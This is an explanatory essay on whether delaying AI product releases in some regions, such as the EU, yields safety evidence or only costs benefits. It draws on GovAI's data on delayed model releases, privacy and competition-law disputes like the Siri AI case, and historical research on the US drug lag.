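# Delayed regional release of AI systems: safety evidence or forgone benefit

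## What a regional delay is, and why some harms appear only after release

Staggered regional release means launching the same product in different countries or regions on different dates. Drug companies have done this for decades, and AI companies do it too. In March 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot, released Claude 3 Opus, a large language model (the kind of system that writes a chatbot's answers). Americans could use it through a web application immediately. People in the European Union waited another 71 days for that application, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, at a time when the model ranked as the most capable available.

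Europeans lost ten weeks' use of the best chatbot on the market. What they may have gained is harder to determine. Other people were using Claude 3 Opus every day during that time, so any fault that appears only in daily use would have appeared among them first. If somebody recorded such faults, and Anthropic or a European authority acted on the record, then Europeans received a safer product than the first users did. Otherwise, the delay did not make the product safer for them. The dispute over regional delay is about which of these outcomes is more common.

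Even in this case the delay was only partial, because Anthropic opened its API, the channel through which software developers build a model into their own applications, on the same day in Europe and the United States. A programmer in Lyon could work with Claude 3 Opus from the start, while a neighbour who only wanted to chat with it had to wait. Some Europeans may also have used it without delay in other companies' products.

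A product's first market is the region where the company releases it first, and a later market is one that receives it afterwards. The launch lag is the time between a product's first release anywhere and its release in a given region. Economists measure lags for medicines in the same way. In Olson (2013), *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, a drug that launches first in the United States has an American launch lag of zero. Non-release (called drug loss for medicines) means that a product on sale elsewhere never reaches the region. While a region is still waiting for a product, nobody can tell non-release from a long lag. With AI the distinction is also less sharp, because a model that arrives a year late may already have a better successor.

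The region that gets new products first can change over time. Between 1982 and 1992, by a count that Olson cites, 44 new drugs launched first in the United States and 260 in the EU. Over the next eleven years, the US figure rose to 156 and the EU figure fell to 151. A delay may also have nothing to do with safety. GovAI attributes most AI delays to regulation, mainly data protection law, and a few to causes such as a shortage of computing power.

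### How a medicine reaches patients

Much of the evidence on regional delay comes from medicines, because regulators have tracked both drug launches and harms for decades. After laboratory and animal work, a company tests a new drug in people in three phases. In phase 1, the company usually gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a dose that the body tolerates. In phase 2, the company gives it to perhaps one or two hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, researchers compare the drug with an alternative, which may be a placebo, by randomly assigning several hundred to several thousand patients to one or the other.

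The company must then apply for approval separately in each jurisdiction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for the United States. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses the application and the European Commission grants the authorisation. In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews the application and the health ministry grants approval. Companies file on different dates in different jurisdictions, agencies work at different speeds, and one agency may want a study that another does not, so a launch lag can build up even if nobody decided that a region should wait. An agency can shorten its own work by using another regulator's assessment in reaching its decision, a practice called reliance.

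American drug law grew largely out of disasters, as the Institute of Medicine report *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) recounts. In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to notify the FDA of a new drug and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Two decades later, thousands of European mothers who had taken the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness gave birth to children with birth defects. Thalidomide was still awaiting approval in the United States. The near miss led Congress to require, from 1962, that companies prove a drug worked before selling it. By the early 1970s drug companies, scientists and consumer groups were complaining that the 1962 rules kept useful medicines from Americans. Both arguments about regional delay, that it protects people and that it deprives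 them of benefits, thus go back to the 1962 law.

Approval does not settle what a drug's risks are. The committee denied that approval is "a singular moment of clarity" and listed the belief that it guarantees safety among the common errors about the FDA system. Post-market surveillance, the organised collection of evidence on harms, begins once a product is in general use. Doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and researchers look for patterns in health records. If the evidence is bad enough, the regulator takes a safety action, meaning a formal step such as a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. This work takes money and staff. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees to speed up reviews, but for the first ten years the law barred the FDA from spending any of them on safety work after approval.

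### The rule of three

A drug that has passed three phases of trials can still cause unexpected harm, mostly because trials are small compared with the population that will take the drug. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of patients. The chance that one patient avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* patients in a trial avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as implausible if its chance is below 5 per cent, so the largest plausible *p* after a trial with no cases satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the largest plausible *p* is about 3/*n*.

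Under the rule of three, if investigators see no cases among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failures therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about three out of four trials of that size will record no cases.

| Patients studied, no cases seen | Highest rate still plausible | Cases that rate would mean among 100,000 users |
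|---|---|---|
| 438 | about 1 in 146 | 685 |
| 900 | 1 in 300 | 333 |
| 1,708 | about 1 in 569 | 176 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Two of those sample sizes come from *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, an analysis of 200 medicines approved between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 patients for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* covers 492 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Almost exactly half had been given to fewer than 1,000 people before approval, and the yearly median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017. The fall does not prove that regulators became careless, because orphan medicines made up 57 per cent of those tested on fewer than 1,000 people, and a company cannot recruit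 thousands of patients with a rare disease. Still, when a typical new medicine reaches its first market, a harm affecting 1 patient in 500 may well be unknown to everyone, including the manufacturer.

The same European analysis offers weak evidence that larger trials alone may not fix this. The medicines that later lost their authorisation had been studied in a median of 1,710 patients before approval, against 947 for those still on the market, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Companies also give up authorisations for commercial reasons, so the comparison is of little use for judging safety either way.

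The figure 3/*n* is an upper limit, not an estimate. Regulatory guidance nevertheless uses it to assign a frequency to some side effects that surface only after approval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the official frequency can therefore be higher than the real one. The rule also assumes that investigators would have recognised a case, but a heart attack in a trial of elderly people, for instance, may be put down to old age. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long before trusting a report of no events.

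The rule applies separately to each subgroup, so a trial reveals less about a subgroup than about its patients as a whole. If a trial of 3,000 includes 150 people over eighty and none of them suffers a particular harm, the result excludes only rates above 1 in 50 for that age group. Some groups hardly take part in trials at all. Olson says trials under-study children, women of childbearing age and the elderly, as well as side effects that arise when patients combine drugs. The National Academies committee noted that taking several drugs at once and taking them for years have both become extremely common. A phase 3 trial may follow patients for some months or a year or two, so it will not find damage that appears after ten years, however many patients it enrols.

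In principle, general use in the first market fills these gaps because it involves large numbers of people, includes the groups that trials left out, and allows time for harms to appear. Decision-makers in a later market can then review the results before exposing their own population.

### How releasing an AI system differs

Part of this reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a company runs 100,000 test conversations and never sees a certain failure. The true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Tests cost little to run, so an AI company can make *n* far larger than a drug company can. But the limit holds only if the test conversations resemble public use, and people trying to misuse a system deliberately try things its testers did not think of. AI also has a counterpart to drug interactions. *OpenAI and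 Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it acknowledged that unforeseen risks could arise, especially if users combined the model with other tools.

Most regions, though, do not require a license to launch a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer such models in Europe, and foreign developers must appoint a representative there (CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026), but companies do not have to wait for a permit. China is the main exception. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes such vetting, says the Chinese government turned a registration process into a licensing regime and now holds a veto over the AI products its citizens can use.

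The United States has become hard to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly authorises no mandatory licence. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, regard it as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign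 governments, which a cautious regulator in a later market would want to know. As of early December 2026, several bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, believe would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

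Ordinarily, then, the company picks the date for each region, and a regulator has no trial results to examine beforehand. But a government can restrict that choice, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had just launched two models, Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. Within days, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

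The same episode illustrates two further differences from medicines. The first is that AI systems keep changing after release. A tablet sold in Osaka contains the same compound as the tablet sold in Boston five years earlier, so what happened to patients in Boston is evidence about the tablet in Osaka. But the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had arranged for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Experience with the June version is therefore only partial evidence about the July version. A later market may get a product from which the company has already removed the known faults, or one that nobody in the first market has used.

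The other difference is the speed of repair. To withdraw a medicine, a company has to reach wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and patients. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it or shut it off for all users at once, which reduces the advantage of waiting. Once the company fixes a fault, users in the first market get the fixed version as soon as anyone else, so the later market has avoided only the harm done between launch and repair. That harm is small if faults are found within days, but it could be large if they take a year to notice.

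One large exception to central repair is a model whose developer has published its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall that file, and governments can do little to delay its arrival in a region. According to CEPS, Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but the weights stayed freely available online.

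### Delay by region and release by user group

Launch dates can also differ between kinds of user. Trusted access means releasing a model to selected organisations before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic first gave an earlier version of Mythos to a selected group including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the US government had approved. O'Brien calls this a "staggered release", though it is staggered by type of user rather than by region.

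Regional launches and trusted access provide different evidence. In a regional launch, early users are determined by where they live, so a whole population is exposed, including children and fraudsters. Under trusted access, the developer chooses users for their skill or need and can ask them to report back. These users are likely to be good at spotting technical faults, but they will reveal very little about how a lonely teenager gets on with the product.

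The two kinds of delay can overlap. CEPS reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic before it got access to Mythos. Nobody had set a later launch date for Europe, but the first places had gone to large American companies and ENISA had to wait.

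## Which AI releases reached some regions late, and why

Most language models reach Europe without delay. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain) collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. Eleven per cent of the releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK.

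GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, but these can hardly be 68 different models. The total is 18 per cent of 375, which matches the sum of the 11 and 7 per cent figures, so GovAI seems to count a model twice if it missed both markets.

Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the late and missing releases. About 26 per cent of its releases came late or not at all to the EU, and about 15 per cent to the UK, so the other three companies' combined rate must be below the 11 per cent average. Some of Meta's cases are unusual because developers in the EU could find the model online but had no permission to build on it. When Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that can interpret images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

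The percentages also count every release equally, whether it was a flagship or a minor variant. So GovAI separately checked who had access to the best model available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by combining results from many benchmarks. By that measure, the UK never waited for the best model, and the EU waited once, for the Claude 3 Opus web application. Most late models were therefore not the best available, and Europeans could usually use something as good or better.

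Delays have also become rarer. GovAI suggests this is because AI companies grew from research groups into businesses with legal departments and a reason to sell everywhere, and because European regulators gradually explained how privacy law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late, although several models were released only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to Europeans' access than European regulation.

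### How GovAI assigned causes

GovAI searched public sources for the most likely primary cause of each late or missing release. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, but says other causes may have contributed. In nine cases it found a different primary cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, and the remaining three cases fall in neither group.

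Public sources contain what companies and regulators choose to disclose, which could bias the result in either direction. A company that is short of computing power may prefer to blame EU regulation, while one that fears an investigation may cite a gradual rollout rather than its legal concerns. Even where regulation was the main cause, the method does not show when the model would have been released otherwise, and some of the 56 might have been late anyway. The figure of 56 is best read as good evidence that regulation is the main cause of delays, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many would disappear if the rules changed.

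The choice of data also limits the findings. Delays are measured relative to the United States, so a model that reaches Americans late does not count as an American delay. The data exclude Chinese developers and France's Mistral. The headline rates group waits of a few days with models that never arrive, although the difference matters greatly to anyone weighing lost benefits.

### Why privacy law holds up a language model

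Data protection law is an obstacle to release, according to GovAI, especially the rules on training with personal data. Companies train language models on text that real people wrote or that mentions real people, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal ground for using such data. Consent is one possible ground, but no developer can ask everybody who ever posted on a public forum. Developers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which holds only if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interests. Europe's data protection authorities had no common position on how this applied to AI models until December 2024.

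Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and the UK in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU that June. But the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google across the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, said Google had not yet given it enough information about privacy. Google postponed the launch, supplied more information, added some controls for users, and launched Bard in the EU on 13 July.

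Meta's assistant, Meta AI, took much longer. In June 2024 the same Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. Meta then delayed the assistant's European launch, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025 as a text chatbot, without the image features that Americans had.

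GovAI found higher barriers for images, audio and live video than for text. This is plausible because a face or voice identifies a person more directly than most sentences do.

Judging by the British figures, how regulators apply a law seems to matter more than its wording. The UK kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays than the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify what it meant for language models. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, because the UK also shares a language with the first market, and GovAI lists missing language support among the non-regulatory causes of delay.

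In a statement quoted in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, study co-author John Lidiard asks policymakers to consider delayed access as one factor when they write and apply AI rules. The study does not assess what Europeans gained from the rules or from the wait.

### Products and features

Counting models misses much of what people wait for. The Claude 3 Opus delay, for example, ended on 14 May 2024 because Anthropic opened its whole web application to the EU that day. Americans and Britons had been using the application since July 2023, so Europeans had waited ten months for the product, and Opus was the best model they missed during that time.

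Markeviciute (2026) wrote in June that a growing number of technology companies were delaying features in the EU or withholding them. Waits in the best-known cases range from under three months to a year and a half. Commentators often cite Threads, Meta's text-based social network, as the start of the pattern, although it is not an AI product.

| Product | First release | First EU release | Wait |
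|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | March 2023 | July 2023 | about 4 months |
| Threads (Meta's social network) | July 2023 | December 2023 | about 5 months |
| Meta AI (assistant in Meta's apps) | September 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months |
| AI Overviews (AI summaries in Google Search) | May 2024 | March 2025 | about 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence (on iPhones) | October 2024 | April 2025 | about 5 months |
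| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

The Apple dates are those in Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

The causes vary more than in GovAI's model data. For Threads, Meta cited uncertainty about upcoming European rules, which observers took to mean the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple blamed the same law for the Apple Intelligence delay. Google never gave a single clear reason for delaying AI Overviews in the EU. By October 2024 it had released them in more than 100 countries, none of them in the EU, so an ordinary slow rollout is unlikely to explain the delay. Britain, where the DMA does not apply, got Threads on the first day and AI Overviews about seven months before the first EU countries.

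Sora is the hardest to classify. A January commentary in Fortune (2025) called it the latest casualty of Europe's "stringent legal landscape". But OpenAI had also underestimated demand so badly that it suspended new sign-ups in the first days after launch, so it had a practical reason to leave out some 500 million potential users for a while, regardless of the law. Sora was also unavailable in the UK as well as the EU, so the DMA can't be the whole explanation.

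### The dispute over Siri AI

The most prominent current case is Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple presented it on 8 June 2026 and said the same day that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads. Apple and the European Commission have since given conflicting reasons for this.

Both accounts start from the same legal duty, Article 6(7) of the DMA. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Apple is a gatekeeper for its iPhone and iPad operating systems, among other services. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products use the same operating system features as its own products. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and operate other apps, a rival assistant must be able to do so too, provided the user consents. The Commission can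 fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches, so it would be risky to launch before resolving any dispute over compliance.

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to security concerns. Apple says the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would require it to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and open files from the day Siri AI launched. It points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants safe access to the same features. It offered to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

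"Absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the next day, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He compared Apple to a driver asking the police for an exemption from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that Apple asked for an exemption of 18 months or more but offered no concrete proposal that would comply with the law. During the exemption, Siri AI would have been the only assistant with full access to the iPhone, and the Commission feared that Apple would use the head start to entrench itself in a new market.

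Apple and the Commission agree that Apple wanted to launch its own assistant first and open the system to rivals over about a year and a half. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, and the Commission calls it an exemption. The DMA allows Siri AI on a condition that Apple will not meet immediately. Apple may be refusing because the condition is dangerous, because it is commercially unwelcome, or for both reasons, and it is hard to tell which. In *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, van Genabith (2026) reports the view of Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple may be counting on frustrated European customers to put pressure on the Commission. Apple has not confirmed this.

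*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Apple's desktop system is not a gatekeeper platform, so the company planned to release Siri AI on Macs without opening the system to rivals. Mac users in the EU had it by October. Evidently neither Apple nor the Commission considers the assistant itself too dangerous for Europeans. Apple says it fears other companies' assistants having deep access to a phone.

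However long Europe waits, American experience with Siri AI can do little to settle the security argument, because Americans will be using the assistant under Apple's control and the dispute is about giving rivals equal access. Evidence about equal access may have to come from Europe. In April 2026 the Commission proposed measures that would require Google to let competing AI services carry out tasks in apps on Android phones, such as sending an email or ordering food. If Google implements them, the EU will be the first market with the kind of access that Apple considers unsafe.

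Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and Apple's Tim Cook held a video call on 30 June, but the launch remained blocked (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). Apple released the year's major software updates on 14 September, according to its *Archive*. On 6 October, van Genabith reported that Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads and that Gurman considered a delay of about five months the best case, which would mean a launch in early 2027. Apple also does not let software developers in the EU test the new Siri features for their iPhone apps.

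### What the delaying rules were for

Nearly all the delays with a known cause came from privacy law or competition law, neither of which is meant to collect safety evidence from the first market. The Irish regulator asked how Google handled personal data, not how often Bard had misled its American users between March and July. Meta's wait ended after a long argument about training data, and Apple's will end when one side gives way on access for rivals. No regulator in these cases based the length of the wait on how many people had to use the product, or for how long, before a harm would become visible.

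The delays sometimes changed the product. Google gave Bard's users more control over their data, and the first European version of Meta AI ran on a model that Meta had not trained on EU users' posts. These are gains for people who care about privacy, but they came from a regulator's questions before the European launch, and the regulator could have asked the same questions without an earlier release in the United States.

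The EU's AI Act could eventually work differently from the GDPR and the DMA. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office, which is much closer to post-market surveillance than anything in the other two laws. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model up to May 2026. However, the rules for general-purpose models had applied only since August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. It is not yet known whether it has done so since August.

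## The view that delay mainly costs benefits

If nobody learns anything useful while a region waits for a product, the people there simply go without it. American doctors and economists made this argument about medicines in the 1970s, when the United States often got new drugs later than Britain. People still cite their figures, sometimes in altered form.

### Counting drugs in Britain and the United States

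William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain because British medical standards were close to American ones and Britain's drug regulator was more permissive. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) covers the new drugs that reached the two countries between 1962 and 1971. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) gives detailed counts for 180 drugs in nine fields of medicine. Fourteen of them reached both countries in the same year. The rest divide as follows, where a drug-year is one year in which only one of the two countries had a drug.

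| Status at the end of 1971 | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in both countries | 43 drugs, 120 drug-years | 25 drugs, 59 drug-years |
| On sale in only one | 77 drugs, 256 drug-years | 21 drugs, 68 drug-years |
| Total | 120 drugs, 376 drug-years | 46 drugs, 127 drug-years |

Britain was ahead by about three to one. The timing suggests that the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy contributed to its lead. Among drugs that reached both countries, the United States led by an average of six months from 1962 to 1965, before the law had taken full effect, and Britain led by an average of 15 months from 1966 to 1971. Sam Kazman reports these averages in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), a polemic from a think tank that campaigns against regulation.

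Wardell (1978), in *A Close Inspection of the 'Calm Look'*, extended the count to 1976. Over those five years, Britain gained 43 drugs that the United States lacked, and the United States gained 14 that Britain lacked. The ratio had hardly changed, but Wardell thought the differences in treatment had narrowed considerably and gave the FDA some of the credit.

A drug-year counts the same for a breakthrough as for a near copy of an older drug, so these totals can't show which country's patients were better off. Wardell (1974) addressed that question in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*. He accepted that new drugs had harmed more people in Britain than in the United States, since Britain had more of them, but he judged this harm very small beside the harm from drugs that doctors had prescribed for years. In a North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, medical treatment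 caused 27 deaths, only two of which involved new or recent drugs. A patient who could not get a new drug would also usually take an older one, which had its own side effects. Britain's losses were modest, and it had gained several plainly useful medicines early.

The hospital figures are weaker evidence than they look. New drugs cause few deaths partly because few patients take them, particularly in a region that receives them late, so deaths per patient treated would be a better comparison. Wardell had no such figures, but he did have a British series of drug-related deaths that supported the same conclusion.

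He credited Britain's gain to permissive approval "coupled with a more rigorous program of postmarketing surveillance," but advocates of faster approval often leave out the surveillance. Britain had eighty part-time doctors following up selected reports of side effects, while the United States produced only a quarter as many reports as Canada in 1971. When the FDA warned in 1966 and 1969 that the contraceptive pill could cause blood clots, it relied entirely on British and Scandinavian studies. American women were already taking the pill by then, so they benefited from foreign evidence without having waited for the product.

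Wardell's account does not fit well with a sharp rise in asthma deaths in Britain in the 1960s, especially among the young. Researchers suspected overuse of inhalers, and one hypothesis blamed a high-strength version of isoproterenol, an old drug. No company had applied to sell that version in the United States. Wardell did not count the episode among the harms of new drugs because isoproterenol was old. That is reasonable for judging the FDA's approval rules, but if the hypothesis is right, Americans were safer because the high-strength version had not reached them.

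### Whether the missing drugs mattered

In 1973, Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, told a Senate committee that the public was not being deprived of safe and effective medicines. His successor, Richard Crout, conceded in 1974 that a significant number of foreign drugs were unavailable in the United States, but said that none was an important therapeutic gain. In Time's *The Drug Lag*, the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, also acknowledged a lag but said it had not deprived the country of any significant breakthrough.

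Some individual cases are hard to reconcile with this. Rifampin was among the least toxic of the highly effective drugs for tuberculosis, a disease that killed 6,292 Americans in 1968, and the United States was the 51st country to get the drug. Crout himself confirmed at the 1974 hearings that the FDA had approved no new drug for high blood pressure in the decade after 1962. A drug that is no better than its rivals on average can also matter a great deal to a patient who cannot tolerate the others.

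In the late 1970s a later commissioner, Donald Kennedy, tried another reply. He pointed out that drugs reach different countries in different orders, so every country lags behind some other. Wardell counted Kennedy's own data for 1976 again, comparing the United States with one country at a time. Germany had introduced 32 new drugs that the United States had not, while the United States had introduced nine that Germany had not. For Britain the figures were 18 and seven. Only Japan was behind the United States, with ten against 13. Wardell warned that one year's launches are a small sample, but they do show that the lags did not cancel out.

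Doctors could not easily judge what they were missing. Wardell found that only six of 45 relevant specialists in Rochester had heard of salbutamol, an inhaled asthma drug that British experts already preferred to every alternative. The British experts estimated that about a fifth of their recent asthma patients would have had a worse outlook without salbutamol and a related drug. This estimate was an opinion, not a measurement, from doctors who had chosen the drugs themselves.

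### Two estimates of deaths from delay

Nitrazepam is a sleeping pill from the same family as Valium, and an overdose of it is much less likely to kill than an overdose of the barbiturates that many people took in the 1960s. Britain had approved such a pill for sleep five years before the United States approved its first, in 1971. Wardell estimated the cost of the delay in three steps:

1. American poison centres had reported 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping drugs over two years, or 757 a year.
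2. Five years at that rate gives nearly 3,800 deaths. Wardell put it at "at least 3,700".
3. By 1971 nitrazepam made up a third of all use of sleeping drugs in New Zealand. If Americans had switched to the same extent, a third of the deaths would have been preventable, which comes to about 1,200.

So 3,700 is the total number of deaths from these drugs. But Henninger, a Wall Street Journal editor, presents it in his encyclopedia article *Drug Lag* as the number of Americans who may have died because of the delay, which is three times Wardell's estimate.

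Even the lower number depends on several assumptions. It assumes that people at risk of an overdose would have switched to the new pill as readily as everyone else, and that almost none of them would then have died from it, even if they took it with alcohol. Wardell himself specified that American doctors would have needed "vigorous promotion and official endorsement" to follow New Zealand. They could already prescribe Valium, but the FDA had not approved it for sleep, so part of the problem was official advice about an available drug. The estimate also omits dependence, which doctors later recognised as a serious harm of this family of drugs. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because poison centres missed many deaths and the count excludes suicides.

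The estimate for beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, is larger and better known. By 1978 three trials had found that two of these drugs, practolol and alprenolol, cut deaths by about 40 per cent in the first year or two after heart attack patients left hospital. Neither was on sale in the United States. Wardell wrote that proper use of practolol there "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year". He cited a letter of his own from 1976 and did not print the calculation. A 40 per cent reduction saves 10,000 people only if 25,000 of those treated would otherwise have died each year. The estimate therefore depends on doctors treating a very large share of heart attack survivors and getting the same results in ordinary practice as in trials.

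Practolol was a poor example. Its largest trial, *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975), enrolled 3,038 patients but had to stop early because the drug was seriously damaging the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen. Britain then restricted it to injections in hospital, which ruled out the long-term tablets that the estimate requires. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. Wardell believed that doctors could by then make the side effects trivial compared with the lives saved, and he pointed out that alprenolol offered a similar benefit without practolol's toxicity. His second point is stronger. If the United States had admitted both drugs early, it would have had practolol's injuries along with alprenolol's benefits.

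The benefit was real. In 1981 the FDA approved a beta-blocker for use after heart attacks and said that it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, concludes from this that as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting for the drug. The article doesn't explain how it reached that figure, but 17,000 deaths a year for about six years gives roughly the same total. That calculation treats the FDA's upper limit as the actual number and assumes that every suitable patient would have received the drug as soon as the first trials reported.

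Other versions count the deaths from too early a date. Henninger writes that beta-blockers for heart attack patients were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, and that they save at least 10,000 lives a year. Multiplying that figure by the nine-year delay would overstate the deaths, at 90,000, because the trials that established the benefit appeared between 1974 and 1976. One beta-blocker, propranolol, had also been sold in the United States since 1967 for other conditions. Before the mid-1970s, European doctors did not know either that these drugs prevented deaths after heart attacks, though early availability gave them the chance to find out.

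### Putting a price on missing and delayed drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to put a monetary value on the overall effect of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared that prediction with the number they did introduce. According to Henninger, the actual average fell from 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law to 16 in the decade after it.

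Peltzman then estimated demand curves for new drugs, which describe how much people would buy at each price. If a patient would pay $30 for a medicine that costs $10, the patient gains $20, and economists call the sum of such gains consumer surplus. Peltzman treated the surplus lost on drugs that never reached the market as a cost of the law. He weighed it against the money that people no longer wasted on drugs that did not work. That saving was small, because such drugs had tended to lose their buyers anyway. He concluded that, on balance, the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

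This result depends on a prediction of what would have happened without the law. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged that drug companies might already have solved the easier problems. Launches of duplicate and combination products began to fall in the late 1950s, though launches of new compounds fell mostly after 1962. Kennedy argued that researchers around the world had already exploited the available biological knowledge. If he was right, Peltzman blamed the law for the absence of drugs that would not have been invented anyway. Wardell agreed that there was a worldwide slowdown but rejected Kennedy's explanation, arguing that biological knowledge was growing faster than ever. Wardell's own comparison with Britain is less open to Kennedy's objection, because a shortage of ideas should have affected both countries.

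Peltzman's main figure is a poor measure of the harm from regional delay, because much of the loss comes from drugs that never existed anywhere. He also made estimates for delay alone. He calculated that a two-year wait for the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have cost the United States $2 billion and led to 13,000 more deaths there. Those drugs were among the greatest successes in the history of medicine, so this is an estimate for a severe case rather than a typical one.

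In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion from the faster drug reviews that company fees paid for after 1992. They converted this gain to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs the FDA approved in this period and companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life, even on extreme assumptions. On these figures, faster review gained at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.

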